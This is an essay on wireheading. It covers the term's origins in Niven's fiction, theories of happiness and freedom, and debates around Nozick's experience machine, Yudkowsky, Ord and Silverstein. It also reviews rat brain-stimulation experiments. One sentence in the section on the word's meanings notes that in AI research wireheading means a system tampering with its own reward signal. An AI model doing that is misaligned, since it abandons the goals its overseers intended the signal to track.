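# Wireheading and the trade-off between freedom and happiness

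## What wireheading is, and the two futures being compared

Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward centres. People ordinarily feel good because of something that happens to them, such as a meal, a joke or a letter from a friend. A wirehead gets the feeling from an electric current instead. The reward centres are the brain regions whose stimulation an animal or a person will work to repeat. Whether stimulating them also produces pleasure is a separate and difficult question.

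People argue about wireheading because it tests the common belief that happiness is all anyone ultimately wants. Suppose a device could make everyone permanently happy. One could answer that freedom would be missing, and that people care about freedom for its own sake. Both "happy" and "free" have several meanings, and the conclusion depends on which ones are used.

The word "wireheading" is also used loosely. LessWrong's *Wireheading*, a reference entry on a forum about rationality and AI, gives the narrow definition and a wider one that covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the things people value. Cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling all qualify under the wider definition. It is a poor starting point for an argument about value because it assumes the pleasure is counterfeit, while the narrow definition leaves that open. *Wireheading Done Right*,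 a blog essay that tries to make the best case for the idea, doesn't require a wire and applies the word to any beings who have changed their "reward architecture" to be happy all the time.

### Where the word comes from

People usually trace wireheading to Larry Niven, an American science fiction writer. The magazine *Galaxy* published his novella "The Organleggers", called "Death by Ecstasy" in later printings, in January 1969 (SFF Remembrance, *Novella Review*, 2025). In the story, set in 2123, police ask a detective, Gil Hamilton, to identify his old friend Owen Jennison, who has starved to death in an armchair, grinning. A small black cylinder called a "droud" sticks out of the top of Jennison's head, and a cord runs from it to a wall socket. Jennison appears to have been a "current addict" (opening pages, available on AbeBooks' page for *Death by Ecstasy*).

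In Niven's world, current addicts have only themselves to blame, because everyone who gets a droud knows what it will do. Hamilton cannot believe that Jennison would have chosen this, and suspects that somebody forced the current on him and left him no way out. He is right, and Jennison was murdered. The distinction between choosing the wire and having it forced on you was therefore in the fiction from early on.

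Niven used the idea of wireheading in 1969, but probably not the word. On a message board thread called *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who had browsed through the 1969 story reported finding "current addiction" but not "wirehead". The word did appear in another Niven story, "The Defenseless Dead", from 1973. One reader's skim is thin evidence, but it fits with the cultural historian Mike Jay, who dates the term to the 1970s. Others on the thread credit William Burroughs and Cordwainer Smith with using the idea in 1959. All three were writing after the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found, in the 1950s, that rats would press a lever to stimulate their own brains. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, traces the term to experiments of that kind.

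The word has since picked up other meanings. Programmers use "wirehead" to mean a hardware hacker, according to the Jargon File. In AI research, "wireheading" also means an AI system tampering with its own reward signal instead of achieving the goals the signal was supposed to track. The rest of this report is about wireheading in humans.

Jay borrowed the word for the title of *Wireheads* (2026), a history of attempts to put technology into the brain. In an interview, Nautilus' *Our Messy Cyborg Past and Future* (2026), Jay offers the "pleasure centre" as an example of a scientific idea that spread beyond scientists' control. Early work suggested that the brain had such a centre and that a current could switch it on. Futurologists and science fiction writers took up the idea, and films such as *Barbarella* made it familiar to the general public. It was already widespread when scientists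 said, two or three decades later, that there was no pleasure centre, and that the brain had a much more complicated system of different neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells) and circuits.

The popular picture of wireheading, in which one wire in one spot produces bliss at the flick of a switch, therefore comes from ideas that neuroscientists have dropped. This doesn't rule out lasting artificial happiness. According to LessWrong, most forms of wireheading proposed so far may only drive a person to keep going, without making them happy, but there seems to be no reason why some other form couldn't produce real pleasure. That is a guess about future technology. It is reasonable to assume in a thought experiment, but it doesn't describe existing electrodes.

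### Pleasure, contentment and satisfaction with life

Pleasure is feeling good at a given moment, as in a hot bath. Contentment is a mood that lasts for hours or months and affects how other experiences feel, so a contented person can have a toothache and stay contented. Satisfaction with one's life is a judgement that it is going well enough as a whole. A doctor in a gruelling year of training may have few pleasures and a low mood and still be satisfied with her life.

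Philosophers have built a theory of happiness on each of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists hedonism, on which happiness is pleasure, alongside the emotional state theory and the life satisfaction theory. In *Happiness and pleasure*, Daniel Haybron (2001) argues against hedonism. He points out that many pleasures don't seem to make anyone happier. He also argues that any believable theory must count mood, life satisfaction or both as part of happiness, and that neither reduces to pleasure, as even sadness can sometimes be pleasant.

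If Haybron is right, a wire that gives someone pleasure does not necessarily make them happy. Someone feeling intense pleasure may be too absorbed to have a settled mood. They may also never judge how their life is going, and it would then be odd to call them satisfied with it. A more sophisticated device could perhaps induce that judgement too, but the current would then make them think their life was going well however it was actually going. Promising people contentment therefore means promising more than pleasure, and the comparison below depends on the promise of contentment.

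"Hedonism" is also the name of a view about well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) defines it as the view that well-being consists of an overall positive balance of pleasure over pain. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, the institute classes the main alternatives to hedonism as desire theories and objective list theories. Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. According to objective list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. The case for wireheading relies on hedonism about well-being. If that view is true, a wirehead who feels wonderful has a wonderful life, however we define "happiness."

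### Why happiness that never fades would be new

The excitement of a pay rise fades after a few months, and people who go through a bad divorce mostly return to about the mood they had before. Psychologists use the term "hedonic set point" for the level to which a person's mood tends to return. Set points differ between people, and some losses affect mood permanently.

To the extent that people have set points, better circumstances can do only so much for their happiness. Each improvement lifts their mood, but they get used to it, their expectations rise, and their mood returns to where it was. Making everyone richer or safer might then add less lasting happiness than one would expect, though it may be worth doing for other reasons. Wireheading looks attractive by comparison because it would change the brain's response to events rather than the events themselves. *Wireheading Done Right*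 therefore puts an account of how emotions change over time first among the things that a good case for wireheading needs.

A brain that gets used to a pay rise might also get used to an electric current. Whether it does is a question for experiments. The thought experiment requires hedonic stability, meaning happiness that does not fall with events, habituation or time, which no ordinary human life has provided.

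### What a wirehead loses if nobody forces them

*Freedom And Equality*, on the blog emptywheel, summarises the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's division of freedom into three forms. People have negative freedom if no one interferes with what they do, positive freedom if they have a rich set of opportunities they can actually use, and republican freedom if they are not subject to another person's arbitrary and unaccountable will. The political philosopher Philip Pettit named this third form "freedom as non-domination" in 1997.

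Non-domination is different from non-interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers on domination often treat master and slave as the most obvious case. If the master is kind, or lives abroad, and never gives an order, nobody is interfering with the slave. But republicans say the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it.

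Anderson's list should also include autonomy, which means directing one's life by one's own values and choices. The other kinds of freedom concern what people do to each other or what options are open, while autonomy concerns what goes on in the person. Someone with every option open and no boss has plenty of liberty, but has little autonomy if they buy whatever the last advertisement suggested and believe whatever the last speaker said.

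A woman might choose the implant herself, knowing exactly what it does and under no pressure, and then leave the current on. No one is interfering with her, and she formally still has her opportunities, since the front door is unlocked, though she has no motive to open it. But she has clearly lost her autonomy, because she no longer weighs things up, makes plans or acts on them, and nothing she might do would change how she feels. She has lost it because the current is so absorbing, not simply because she has an implant. A device that raised her mood a little and left her able to think and plan might not reduce her autonomy at all.

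Whether anyone dominates her depends on who controls the switch. If she controls it and can still use it, perhaps nobody dominates her. But wireheads who do nothing need looking after, and whoever runs the machines that feed them could presumably also turn the current down. In that case the wireheads are in the position of the slave with the kindly master, even if the operator never turns it down. So domination is a serious risk in a world of wireheads, but good design could in principle prevent it. It is much less clear that design could prevent the loss of autonomy, as long as the current replaces any life the person might direct.

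### Terminal and instrumental value

A man takes the bus across town to see his sister. He values the bus ride instrumentally, for what it leads to. If his sister moved in next door, he would give up the bus and not miss it. But he values seeing her for its own sake, which makes it a terminal value (philosophers also say "final value"). If someone asked him what the visit was for, he would probably find the question strange. Something can be valued in both ways, as the visit would be if he also went for the lunch she cooks him.

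Something we value instrumentally, such as the bus, can be replaced without loss by anything that does the same job. But when we replace something we value terminally, we lose something, even if the replacement is very good.

The distinction matters for wireheading because freedom may be valuable in both ways. It is useful because people who run their own lives can leave a bad job or a bad marriage, and they usually know better than anyone else what suits them. If freedom is valuable only because it is useful, then it is like the bus, and a device that reliably makes people happy makes it unnecessary. If people also value freedom for its own sake, the device leaves them without something they cared about, however good they feel. But a terminal value can be small, and even a large one can be outweighed, just as the man might skip the visit for a good enough reason.

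### The two futures

In the first future, **guaranteed contentment**, direct stimulation keeps everyone reliably happy. The thought experiment assumes that the technology works, so people enjoy their state rather than just feeling driven to prolong it, and their happiness has hedonic stability. Machines keep their bodies fed and healthy, so nobody starves as Owen Jennison did, but nobody directs their own life. LessWrong describes a very similar civilisation of wireheads tended by robots, and calls it a state of maximum happiness without art, love or scientific discovery. This future differs from the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people the experiences of a life they like, whereas wireheading only has to supply the good feeling.

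The scenario leaves open whether people agreed to the stimulation or had it imposed on them, whether they can go back, and whether anyone is in charge of the machines. Each of these would change how bad the loss of freedom is, so anyone arguing about guaranteed contentment has to specify which version they mean.

In the other future, **uncertain freedom**, people direct their own lives, and no one can reliably estimate their odds of ending up happy. Some will be miserable, a few of them because of their own choices. This future could be far richer and kinder than the present, or worse. It could also include pleasure technology. For example, someone might spend an evening with a mild form of stimulation and return to her own plans in the morning.

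The comparison deliberately gives guaranteed contentment every advantage in happiness. If the contentment were patchy, people could reject it for that reason alone, and nobody would learn what they thought about freedom. This assumption leaves two questions. Does guaranteed contentment lose something of value even if everyone living in it feels fine? If so, on what basis could people choose between that loss and the risk of unhappiness that comes with freedom?

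## The argument that guaranteed contentment gives up freedom, and the hedonist reply

The case against guaranteed contentment has six steps. The freedom in question is autonomy.

1. In guaranteed contentment, nobody directs their own life.
2. People value directing their own lives for its own sake, and not only because it tends to make them happy.
3. If people value something for its own sake, and go on valuing it after careful thought, then it is probably worth having for its own sake.
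4. Guaranteed contentment therefore lacks something worth having, however happy everyone is.
5. That loss is greater than the gain in happiness.
6. People should therefore choose uncertain freedom.

Step 1 is true by stipulation here, though whether a real implant would have this effect is an empirical question. Step 2 is an empirical claim about human psychology, and people could be wrong about why they value their freedom. Steps 3 and 5 are evaluative claims about what is worth having and how much it is worth, and nobody could settle them just by learning more about brains or opinions. Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions.

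People often argue only as far as step 4 but write as if they had reached step 6. Someone could agree that wireheads lose something important and still think that ending misery is worth the loss. Most of the writers below argue about steps 2 and 3 and offer very little support for step 5.

### Dostoevsky's Inquisitor and Huxley's Savage

One of the best-known speeches against freedom appears in Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha a story in which Christ returns to earth in Seville during the Inquisition. The Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal, has Christ arrested and then visits his cell to explain why the Church no longer wants him.

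In the Gospels, the devil invites Christ to turn stones into bread, and Christ refuses. The Inquisitor thinks he should have accepted. He argues that free people will never manage to share bread among themselves, and that having to decide what is right and wrong torments them. Eventually they will beg the Church, "Make us your slaves, but feed us." The Church will organise their work and their games, let them sin, answer every question that troubles their consciences, and so give them "quiet humble happiness".

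If the Inquisitor is right, nearly everyone would be glad to get rid of their freedom, and step 2 is false. But his evidence is poor. The people who surrender in his story are starving, so their choice mostly shows how terrible hunger is, and they may still have valued their freedom a great deal. The Inquisitor also boasts that people who have handed over their freedom are surer than ever that they are free. If they didn't care about freedom, he would have no reason to keep up the pretence.

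His subjects wouldn't be reliably happy either. They would tremble at the Church's anger, and their hundred thousand rulers would be miserable because they would know that the heaven they promised didn't exist. Alyosha doubts that such self-sacrificing rulers have ever lived, and thinks the Inquisitors simply want power. Direct stimulation could spare the subjects this fear, since an electric current works regardless of what people believe, but it wouldn't make the people in charge more trustworthy.

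Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a society much closer to guaranteed contentment. The state conditions people from infancy to like the lives it has planned for them, and a drug called soma relieves any bad moods that remain. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside this society on a reservation, and late in the novel he argues about it with Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers. Mond calls soma "Christianity without tears". He argues that two or three tablets make people calm and patient and reconcile them to their enemies, which used to take years of hard moral training.

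Study guides such as Shmoop's *Brave New World Freedom and Confinement Quotes* and SparkNotes reprint the exchange between the Savage and Mond about unhappiness. The Savage rejects comfort and asks for God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that the Savage is "claiming the right to be unhappy", and the Savage defiantly agrees. Mond lists what he thinks comes with that right, including old age, syphilis, cancer, hunger, lice, typhoid and constant fear of what tomorrow may bring, and after a long silence the Savage claims them all.

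The Savage's answer is stirring but concedes too much. People can be free without getting typhoid, and they can build sewers to prevent it. When people direct their own lives, some of their choices may go badly, so freedom carries a risk of unhappiness. Mond treats that risk as if it were unhappiness itself, and the Savage doesn't object. In a foreword to a later edition of *Brave New World*, Huxley wrote that the story's most serious defect was that the Savage could choose only between an insane life in Utopia and a primitive one in a village. The choice between guaranteed contentment and uncertain freedom may also be too narrow. The philosopher David Pearce, for example, thinks that biotechnology could lift everyone's mood and leave them free to live as they please.

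In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Huxley listed the abolition of free will and the happiness of his imagined society as separate ingredients. "Methodical conditioning" abolished free will, and regular doses of a drug, soma, made the resulting servitude acceptable. A reformer could in principle stop the conditioning and keep the soma available. Guaranteed contentment does not allow this separation, because the electric current that makes people happy also stops them from running their own lives.

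### Nozick's reasons for staying out of the machine

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp told Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 8*, that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish." Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. You would pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years' worth. In the tank, you would believe it was all really happening.

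In Nozick's second version, from 1989, you plug in for the rest of your life. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so you don't need to stay out to look after anyone. Nozick also ruled out comparisons with a life of torture. He asks whether plugging in would give you the best possible life, as it should if all that matters is how life feels from the inside.

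He thought that most of us would refuse, and in 1974 he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has been in the tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", not brave or kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines us to a reality made by people and cuts us off from anything deeper.

Nozick then imagined two more machines to address the shortcomings of the original. A "transformation machine" could first make you brave and kind, and a "result machine" could produce in the world whatever you would have produced. He still felt that something was missing, and he was most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us". He suggested that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

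Nozick was more explicit about freedom in 1989, when he wrote that a person on the machine would make no choices and "certainly would not choose anything freely". He added that we want to actually choose, not merely appear to. His claim that the user makes no choices is plausible if the experiences are fixed in advance, as he assumed. But if the machine responded to the user's decisions, as a computer game does, the user would make real decisions about an unreal world. Lack of freedom and lack of reality are therefore separate objections, and someone who refuses the machine may hold only one of them.

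*The Matrix* has probably made this confusion worse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the film should not guide anyone's reading of Nozick, because its machines have conquered and enslaved humanity. Viewers who side with the rebels may be objecting to slavery, an objection Nozick removes by making his aliens friendly.

Nozick thought we desire contact with reality because it is valuable, rather than that it is valuable because we desire it. But he also called happiness precious and "perhaps even preeminent", and he did not object to short visits to the machine. To show that other things count too, he asked readers to imagine two lives with the same total happiness, one getting steadily happier and the other steadily less happy. He thought most people would prefer the first and would give up some happiness to have it, but he allowed that the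 choice might be different if the declining life contained vastly more happiness. Similarly, a large enough gain in happiness could outweigh a loss of freedom. Nozick's argument supports the claim that guaranteed contentment lacks something worth having (step 4), but it leaves open whether the loss exceeds the gain (step 5).

### Yudkowsky's pill

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) applied similar reasoning to a drug in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing, because taking them would be far more fun than doing the work. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them, and each man was surprised by the other's attitude.

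Stock's prediction seems to assume that scientists do science for the joy of it. Yudkowsky answers that this would need a lot of support. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence of our decisions that counts, not just that it plays a part in most of them or even that it is the most important consequence of every one. He gives the example of taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. The pill reduces his pain, but he may have taken it mainly to finish the post. He can value being free of the headache both for its own sake and as a means of getting on with his work.

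This is a good test of step 2, and the joy pill is a way to apply it. The pill gives a person all the happiness of making a discovery without the discovery. Anyone who imagines taking it and still feels that something is missing must care about something besides the happiness, unless they have imagined the pill incorrectly.

However, Yudkowsky doesn't think discoveries are valuable by themselves. He would see no value in a screensaver making beautiful pictures that nobody ever saw. He thinks full value requires both a real achievement and a person who enjoys it. If the same is true of freedom, then a free life without joy also lacks one of the two things that matter, and his view gives little support to someone who would accept any amount of misery to stay free.

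He judges how well a future has gone by how people feel and also by "whether they got there as a result of their own efforts". It would matter to him if an "external puppet master" had arranged everything, even if the people never found out. So in his view, if two futures contained exactly the same feelings, the one with the puppet master would be worse.

One reader thought this put too much weight on effort. It sounded to him like telling people with depression to work through it and enjoy the triumph, when a pill could cure them. Another reader answered that depression makes it hard to accomplish anything, so a cure gives people back much more than happiness. I think the second answer shows what Yudkowsky should have said. What matters is whether people can still act on their own plans after they get help, not whether they needed it, since nobody gets anywhere entirely by their own efforts.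 People can still do so after taking an antidepressant, but not with the wire in guaranteed contentment.

### Why the wire is harder to accept than the machine

A woman on Nozick's experience machine seems to herself to be struggling with a chapter, changing the ending and celebrating with friends. In wireheading, the current supplies the good feeling without any simulated events, so she neither acts nor seems to herself to be acting.

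The difference matters because people can reject the wire and still hold that only experience counts. The philosopher Richard Kraut (2024) defends experientialism, the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, and that pleasure is only one element of a good experience. On this view, the machine could provide an excellent life because it offers the experience of friendship, hard work and making up one's mind. The wire offers only pleasure. Hedonists can't draw this distinction, because hedonism implies that the wire gives people the better life if it produces more pleasure than the machine.

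Wireheading is less objectionable than the experience machine in one respect, because it need not deceive anybody. A wirehead can know that she is sitting in a chair with an electrode in her head. The Internet Encyclopedia makes a similar point about the "experience pill", a variation on Nozick's case in which a drug changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. People who refuse the pill can't be refusing an illusion, though they may object to having feelings that don't fit their situation. Much of what Nozick wrote about contact with reality therefore has less force against wireheading, and the objection has to rest more heavily on the loss of an active life.

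### Ord's reply: not wanting the pill doesn't make it bad for you

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments under *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Ord distinguishes two views called hedonism. Psychological hedonism holds that people ultimately aim at their own happiness. Ord thinks it is false and that this is fortunate, because people who help a lover out of love end up happier than people who do it to become happier. He thinks the other view, hedonism about well-being, is true.

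Yudkowsky's refusal counts against the first view, which is about what people would do, but not against the second, which is about what they should do. Ord argues that someone could consistently fight to avoid the pill and also believe that their life would go better if somebody slipped it into their drink.

 

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, finds the same gap in Nozick's argument. Saying that something "matters" can mean that we care about it or that it makes our lives go better, and Nozick slides from one meaning to the other. To show that caring about something doesn't make it good for us, Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have added a powerfully addictive chemical to cigarettes. Nearly everyone wants to smoke, for its own sake and more than anything else, although smoking gives them no pleasure and makes them neglect the rest of their lives. They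 even turn down a cure, yet it is hard to believe that smoking is good for them.

Silverstein's example of the smokers refutes the idea that whatever people want for its own sake is good for them. Step 3 is more cautious, since it covers only what people still value after careful thought. The smokers don't understand their own craving, while people who value freedom can usually say something about why they do. Still, the step is at best an inference to the most likely explanation, as the Internet Encyclopedia says of Nozick's argument. Many people care about reality or freedom for its own sake, and one explanation is that these things are valuable. Others include a simple preference for the way things already are, which researchers have looked for in surveys about the machine.

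Ord also argued for hedonism about well-being. He finds that almost everything we want for ourselves makes us happier, and that when we ask whether we would still want it without the happiness, we usually say no. When people say yes, he suspects they have failed to imagine the happiness gone. This argument is in tension with his reply to Yudkowsky, because if our not wanting the pill is poor evidence of what is good for us, so are the wants that seem to favour happiness.

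His second reason is that nothing can make our lives better or worse unless it affects our mental states. On this view, what somebody does behind closed doors can't harm us if we never learn about it. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, also treats this "experience requirement" as the right motivation for hedonism. The requirement is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's undetected puppet master, but much less of one for the case against wireheading, because the wire removes the experience of deciding and doing things. Kraut can accept the requirement and still deny that pleasure is the only good experience. To get from the requirement to hedonism, Ord needs the further claim that happiness best explains why some mental states are worth more than others, and that claim is the point in dispute.

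Ord's third reason is that desire theories have trouble deciding which wants to count. Some wants rest on false beliefs, such as wanting a Ferrari because one thinks it is safer. And if he and his wife each want the other's life to go well, it would be odd to count each of them twice. These difficulties are real, but they don't apply to an objective list theory that includes autonomy, because on such a theory the value of autonomy doesn't depend on anyone wanting it.

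Even if Ord is right about well-being, guaranteed contentment could still lack something worth having, because well-being may not be the only thing of value. Ord says that the happiest life needn't be the most interesting or the most ethical. Silverstein suggests that a life on the machine may strike us as ugly or unworthy of a human being and still be good for the person living it. The philosopher James Griffin disagrees, and insists that he would choose reality because it would make his own life better. Silverstein replies that Griffin gives no argument for this, and doubts that anyone can tell whether such a reaction is about well-being or some other kind of value.

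To defend guaranteed contentment fully, a hedonist must also claim that only well-being counts when we compare futures. Ord, who leans towards utilitarianism, comes close to this when he says that the most ethical life is the one that leads to the greatest total happiness. Another reader asked him whether the greatest total wouldn't mean turning everyone into wireheads in vats. In the real world, a utilitarian can easily justify refusing the wire because she can do more good by helping others. She loses that reason in guaranteed contentment, where everyone is already happy and machines do all the work.

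### Is freedom like the bus?

A simpler hedonist reply is that people value freedom only because it usually makes them happy. If so, nobody would miss it once wireheading had made them happy.

Crisp, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia describes, holds happiness fixed by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. One is rich, successful and autonomously chosen, and the other is spent on an experience machine. If only happiness counts, the two are equally good, yet the first seems better to most people. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that the real life also does more for others, so we may be admiring its moral worth. The first life is also both real and freely chosen, so people may prefer it for its reality rather than its freedom.

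A cleaner test would compare two women who live in the real world, do the same things and feel the same. One makes her own decisions, and a hidden manipulator makes the other's for her. If freedom were only a means to happiness, there would be no reason to prefer either life. Anyone who would prefer the first life, for themselves or their daughter, values freedom for more than its effects on happiness. But this preference may be very weak. It might decide between equally happy lives and still count for almost nothing against the large gain in happiness that the wire offers.

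### Silverstein's reply: pleasure taught us to want freedom

Silverstein accepts that people want things other than happiness, and want some of them more than happiness. Drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he argues that people come to want these things because they bring happiness, which strengthens the desire for them until people want them for their own sake. For example, Silverstein might take up philosophy because he enjoys it, come to want it for its own sake, and continue for a while after he stopped enjoying it.

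People who chase happiness directly tend not to find it, which the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Experience therefore weakens the desire to pursue only happiness and strengthens desires for things like friendship and autonomy, because these bring lasting happiness. On this account, people recoil from the machine because they learned their desires in a world where losing touch with reality nearly always ends in suffering. The machine is an exception, so their reactions to it can't be trusted. Silverstein concludes that our desire to stay connected to reality is good, even though our lives would go better on the machine.

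The same explanation applies to freedom. A teenager who picks her own friends and hobbies enjoys them more than the ones her parents picked, and she grows up wanting to choose for herself. By the time somebody offers her the wire, she wants her freedom even if keeping it makes her less happy.

The Internet Encyclopedia's main objection is that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, and that people who turn down the machine are a counterexample to it. Silverstein could then only appeal to unconscious desires for pleasure, which nobody has proved. This is a little unfair to him. He says that past happiness shaped our desires, not that we now secretly want happiness. He also says that his argument would survive even if happiness were only a large part of the explanation. The encyclopedia does allow for a weaker version, in which some people refuse the machine to avoid immediate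 distress, just as people put off going to the dentist.

A bigger problem is that where a desire came from doesn't settle whether its object is valuable. A boy may learn to be honest because his parents praised him for it, and honesty may still be worth having. If origins did discredit values, the value of happiness would be in doubt too. Humans presumably evolved to feel good because good feelings got their ancestors to eat, mate and look after their children. A critic could say that we value happiness only because we evolved to, but that would be no better an argument against happiness than Silverstein's is against freedom.

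Silverstein replies that all our desires point back to happiness, which would be a strange coincidence unless happiness were the one thing good in itself. But the link between happiness and desire could run the other way. Nozick describes a man who takes pleasure in his family's love because he values being loved and believes he is. If people are generally like that, happiness accompanies the things they value because they value them, and there is no coincidence for hedonism to explain.

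Silverstein's theory has testable consequences. He concedes that enough unpleasant experience would eventually wear away even his desire to do philosophy. If so, people whose choices had mostly gone badly should come to care less about choosing. The theory also assumes that pleasure trains desire. His joyless smokers want cigarettes intensely without enjoying them. If real brains can work that way, an electric current could leave people wanting more of it without making them happy.

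## Animal experiments on direct stimulation of reward centres

Wireheading could guarantee contentment only if an electric current could make people happy and keep them happy. Most of the evidence on the effects of such a current comes from rats and mice. The effect is stable in some of these animals, which work for the current at the same rate every day for months. It is much less clear that the current makes them happy, and some kinds of stimulation probably don't.

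### Olds, Milner and a misplaced electrode

James Olds was a psychologist with almost no experience of brain surgery when he went to Montreal to work under Donald Hebb. Peter Milner, then a graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Olds aimed for the midbrain of his first rat but put the electrode well forward in the forebrain. He let the rat walk around a table top and switched the current on from time to time. The rat kept returning to wherever it had been when the current came on. In a 1956 article excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds wrote that the experimenters could soon steer the rat to almost any spot in a box by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction.

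Olds and Milner put rats in a box with a large lever that sent current into the rat's brain (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954). *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a post on the neuroscience blog NeuWrite West, describes the procedure. The lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. The experimenters calculated the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. They counted a brain site as rewarding if the rat pressed more while the lever was live, and as punishing if it pressed less.

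Olds and Milner found that electrical stimulation was rewarding at some sites in the rat brain, punishing at others and neutral at the rest. They described the current's control over rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, as "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" previously used in animal experiments.

Researchers saw rats press a lever for brain stimulation and inferred that the rats felt pleasure. According to Norgren, psychologists at the time treated "reinforcement", meaning anything that makes an animal repeat an action, as a synonym for reward, and they took reward to mean pleasure. The inference therefore came from their vocabulary, and no experiment had tested it.

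An earlier experiment on cats gave some independent evidence that the stimulation was pleasurable. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in the brains of cats, and three of the sites made the cats purr. All three were in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later found that rats pressed fastest and for the weakest currents. But cats also purr when they are hurt, so the purring is only weak evidence of pleasure.

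### How stable the effect is

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports an early attempt to sample the midbrain and forebrain with 76 electrodes. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of the sites, avoided it at 11 and did neither at the other 29.

A rat that got no current pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour by accident, because the pedal was in front of the only opening in the box. Olds took 200 presses an hour as a clear sign of reward. Rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus often reached 5,000 an hour, and rats with electrodes at a site in the midbrain had the highest rates, around 7,000.

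Rats that could use the pedal for an hour a day usually kept pressing it at the same rate for as many days or months as Olds tested them. One rat responded to a range of current levels in the same way every day for eight months. The rats didn't seem to get used to the stimulation in the way that people get used to a pay rise.

However, guaranteed contentment would require more than an hour of stimulation a day. When Olds let rats stimulate themselves for 48 hours, the results depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing the pedal for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down a lot. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times in 24 hours. So animals tire of some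 rewarding stimulation, and two days is too short a test to show that they would never tire of the rest.

The rats also didn't always want as much current as they could get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers. Both levers delivered a burst of stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. Over sessions of four and six hours, each rat switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within fairly narrow limits.

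A newer method, optogenetics, has produced similar results. Researchers make chosen nerve cells sensitive to light and switch them on with a laser through an optical fibre. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice press a lever to activate cells that release the neurotransmitter dopamine. The mice did not slow down, as mice pressing for food do once they have had enough. When the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each burst, the mice adjusted their pace, as if to keep the rate of stimulation steady.

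*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes ordinary pleasures as a cycle of wanting, enjoyment and temporary satisfaction. It suggests that brain stimulation which activates dopamine systems fairly directly may lack the last phase. An animal might then never have enough, either because its enjoyment never fades or because its wanting never stops. Lasting enjoyment would be promising for anyone who hopes to build a device that keeps people at one comfortable level, but counting how often an animal presses for stimulation cannot show which explanation is right.

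### The rats that neglected their food

The best-known story about these experiments is that rats chose electrical stimulation over food until they starved. The story has a basis in fact, but the result depended on the experimental conditions.

Olds kept one rat without food for 24 hours and then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. Halfway down the right arm, the rat received electrical stimulation to its brain. It learned to go to that point, where it always stopped, and it never reached the food. The experiment does not show whether a rat deprived of food for longer would do the same.

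*On the neural computation of utility* summarises later studies with more alarming results. The rats in those studies could get brief, intense bursts of current to the lateral hypothalamus whenever they liked, but they had only one opportunity a day to eat. They gave up the meal to keep stimulating themselves. Because the experiments combined a strong current at a very effective site with a short, competing mealtime, we can't infer that a rat with food always beside it would starve, or that rats would make the same choice with a weaker current.

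Animals can prefer a natural reward to weak brain stimulation. *On the neural computation of utility* describes a rat that could work for either sugar water or brain stimulation. When each burst of stimulation contained only a few pulses, the rat chose the sugar almost every time, and when the bursts contained more pulses, it chose the stimulation. It also passed up medium-strength bursts that it had worked for when there was no sugar, so it was apparently weighing the two rewards against each other. If people are similar, mild stimulation could leave their other motives intact, and the loss of autonomy would depend on the strength of the stimulation.

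Rats will endure considerable pain for strong electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Olds let rats stimulate themselves three times at one lever, then made them cross an electrified grid to get three more bursts at another. He raised the shock to their feet until they refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours did for a meal. In some cases, Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong as hunger.

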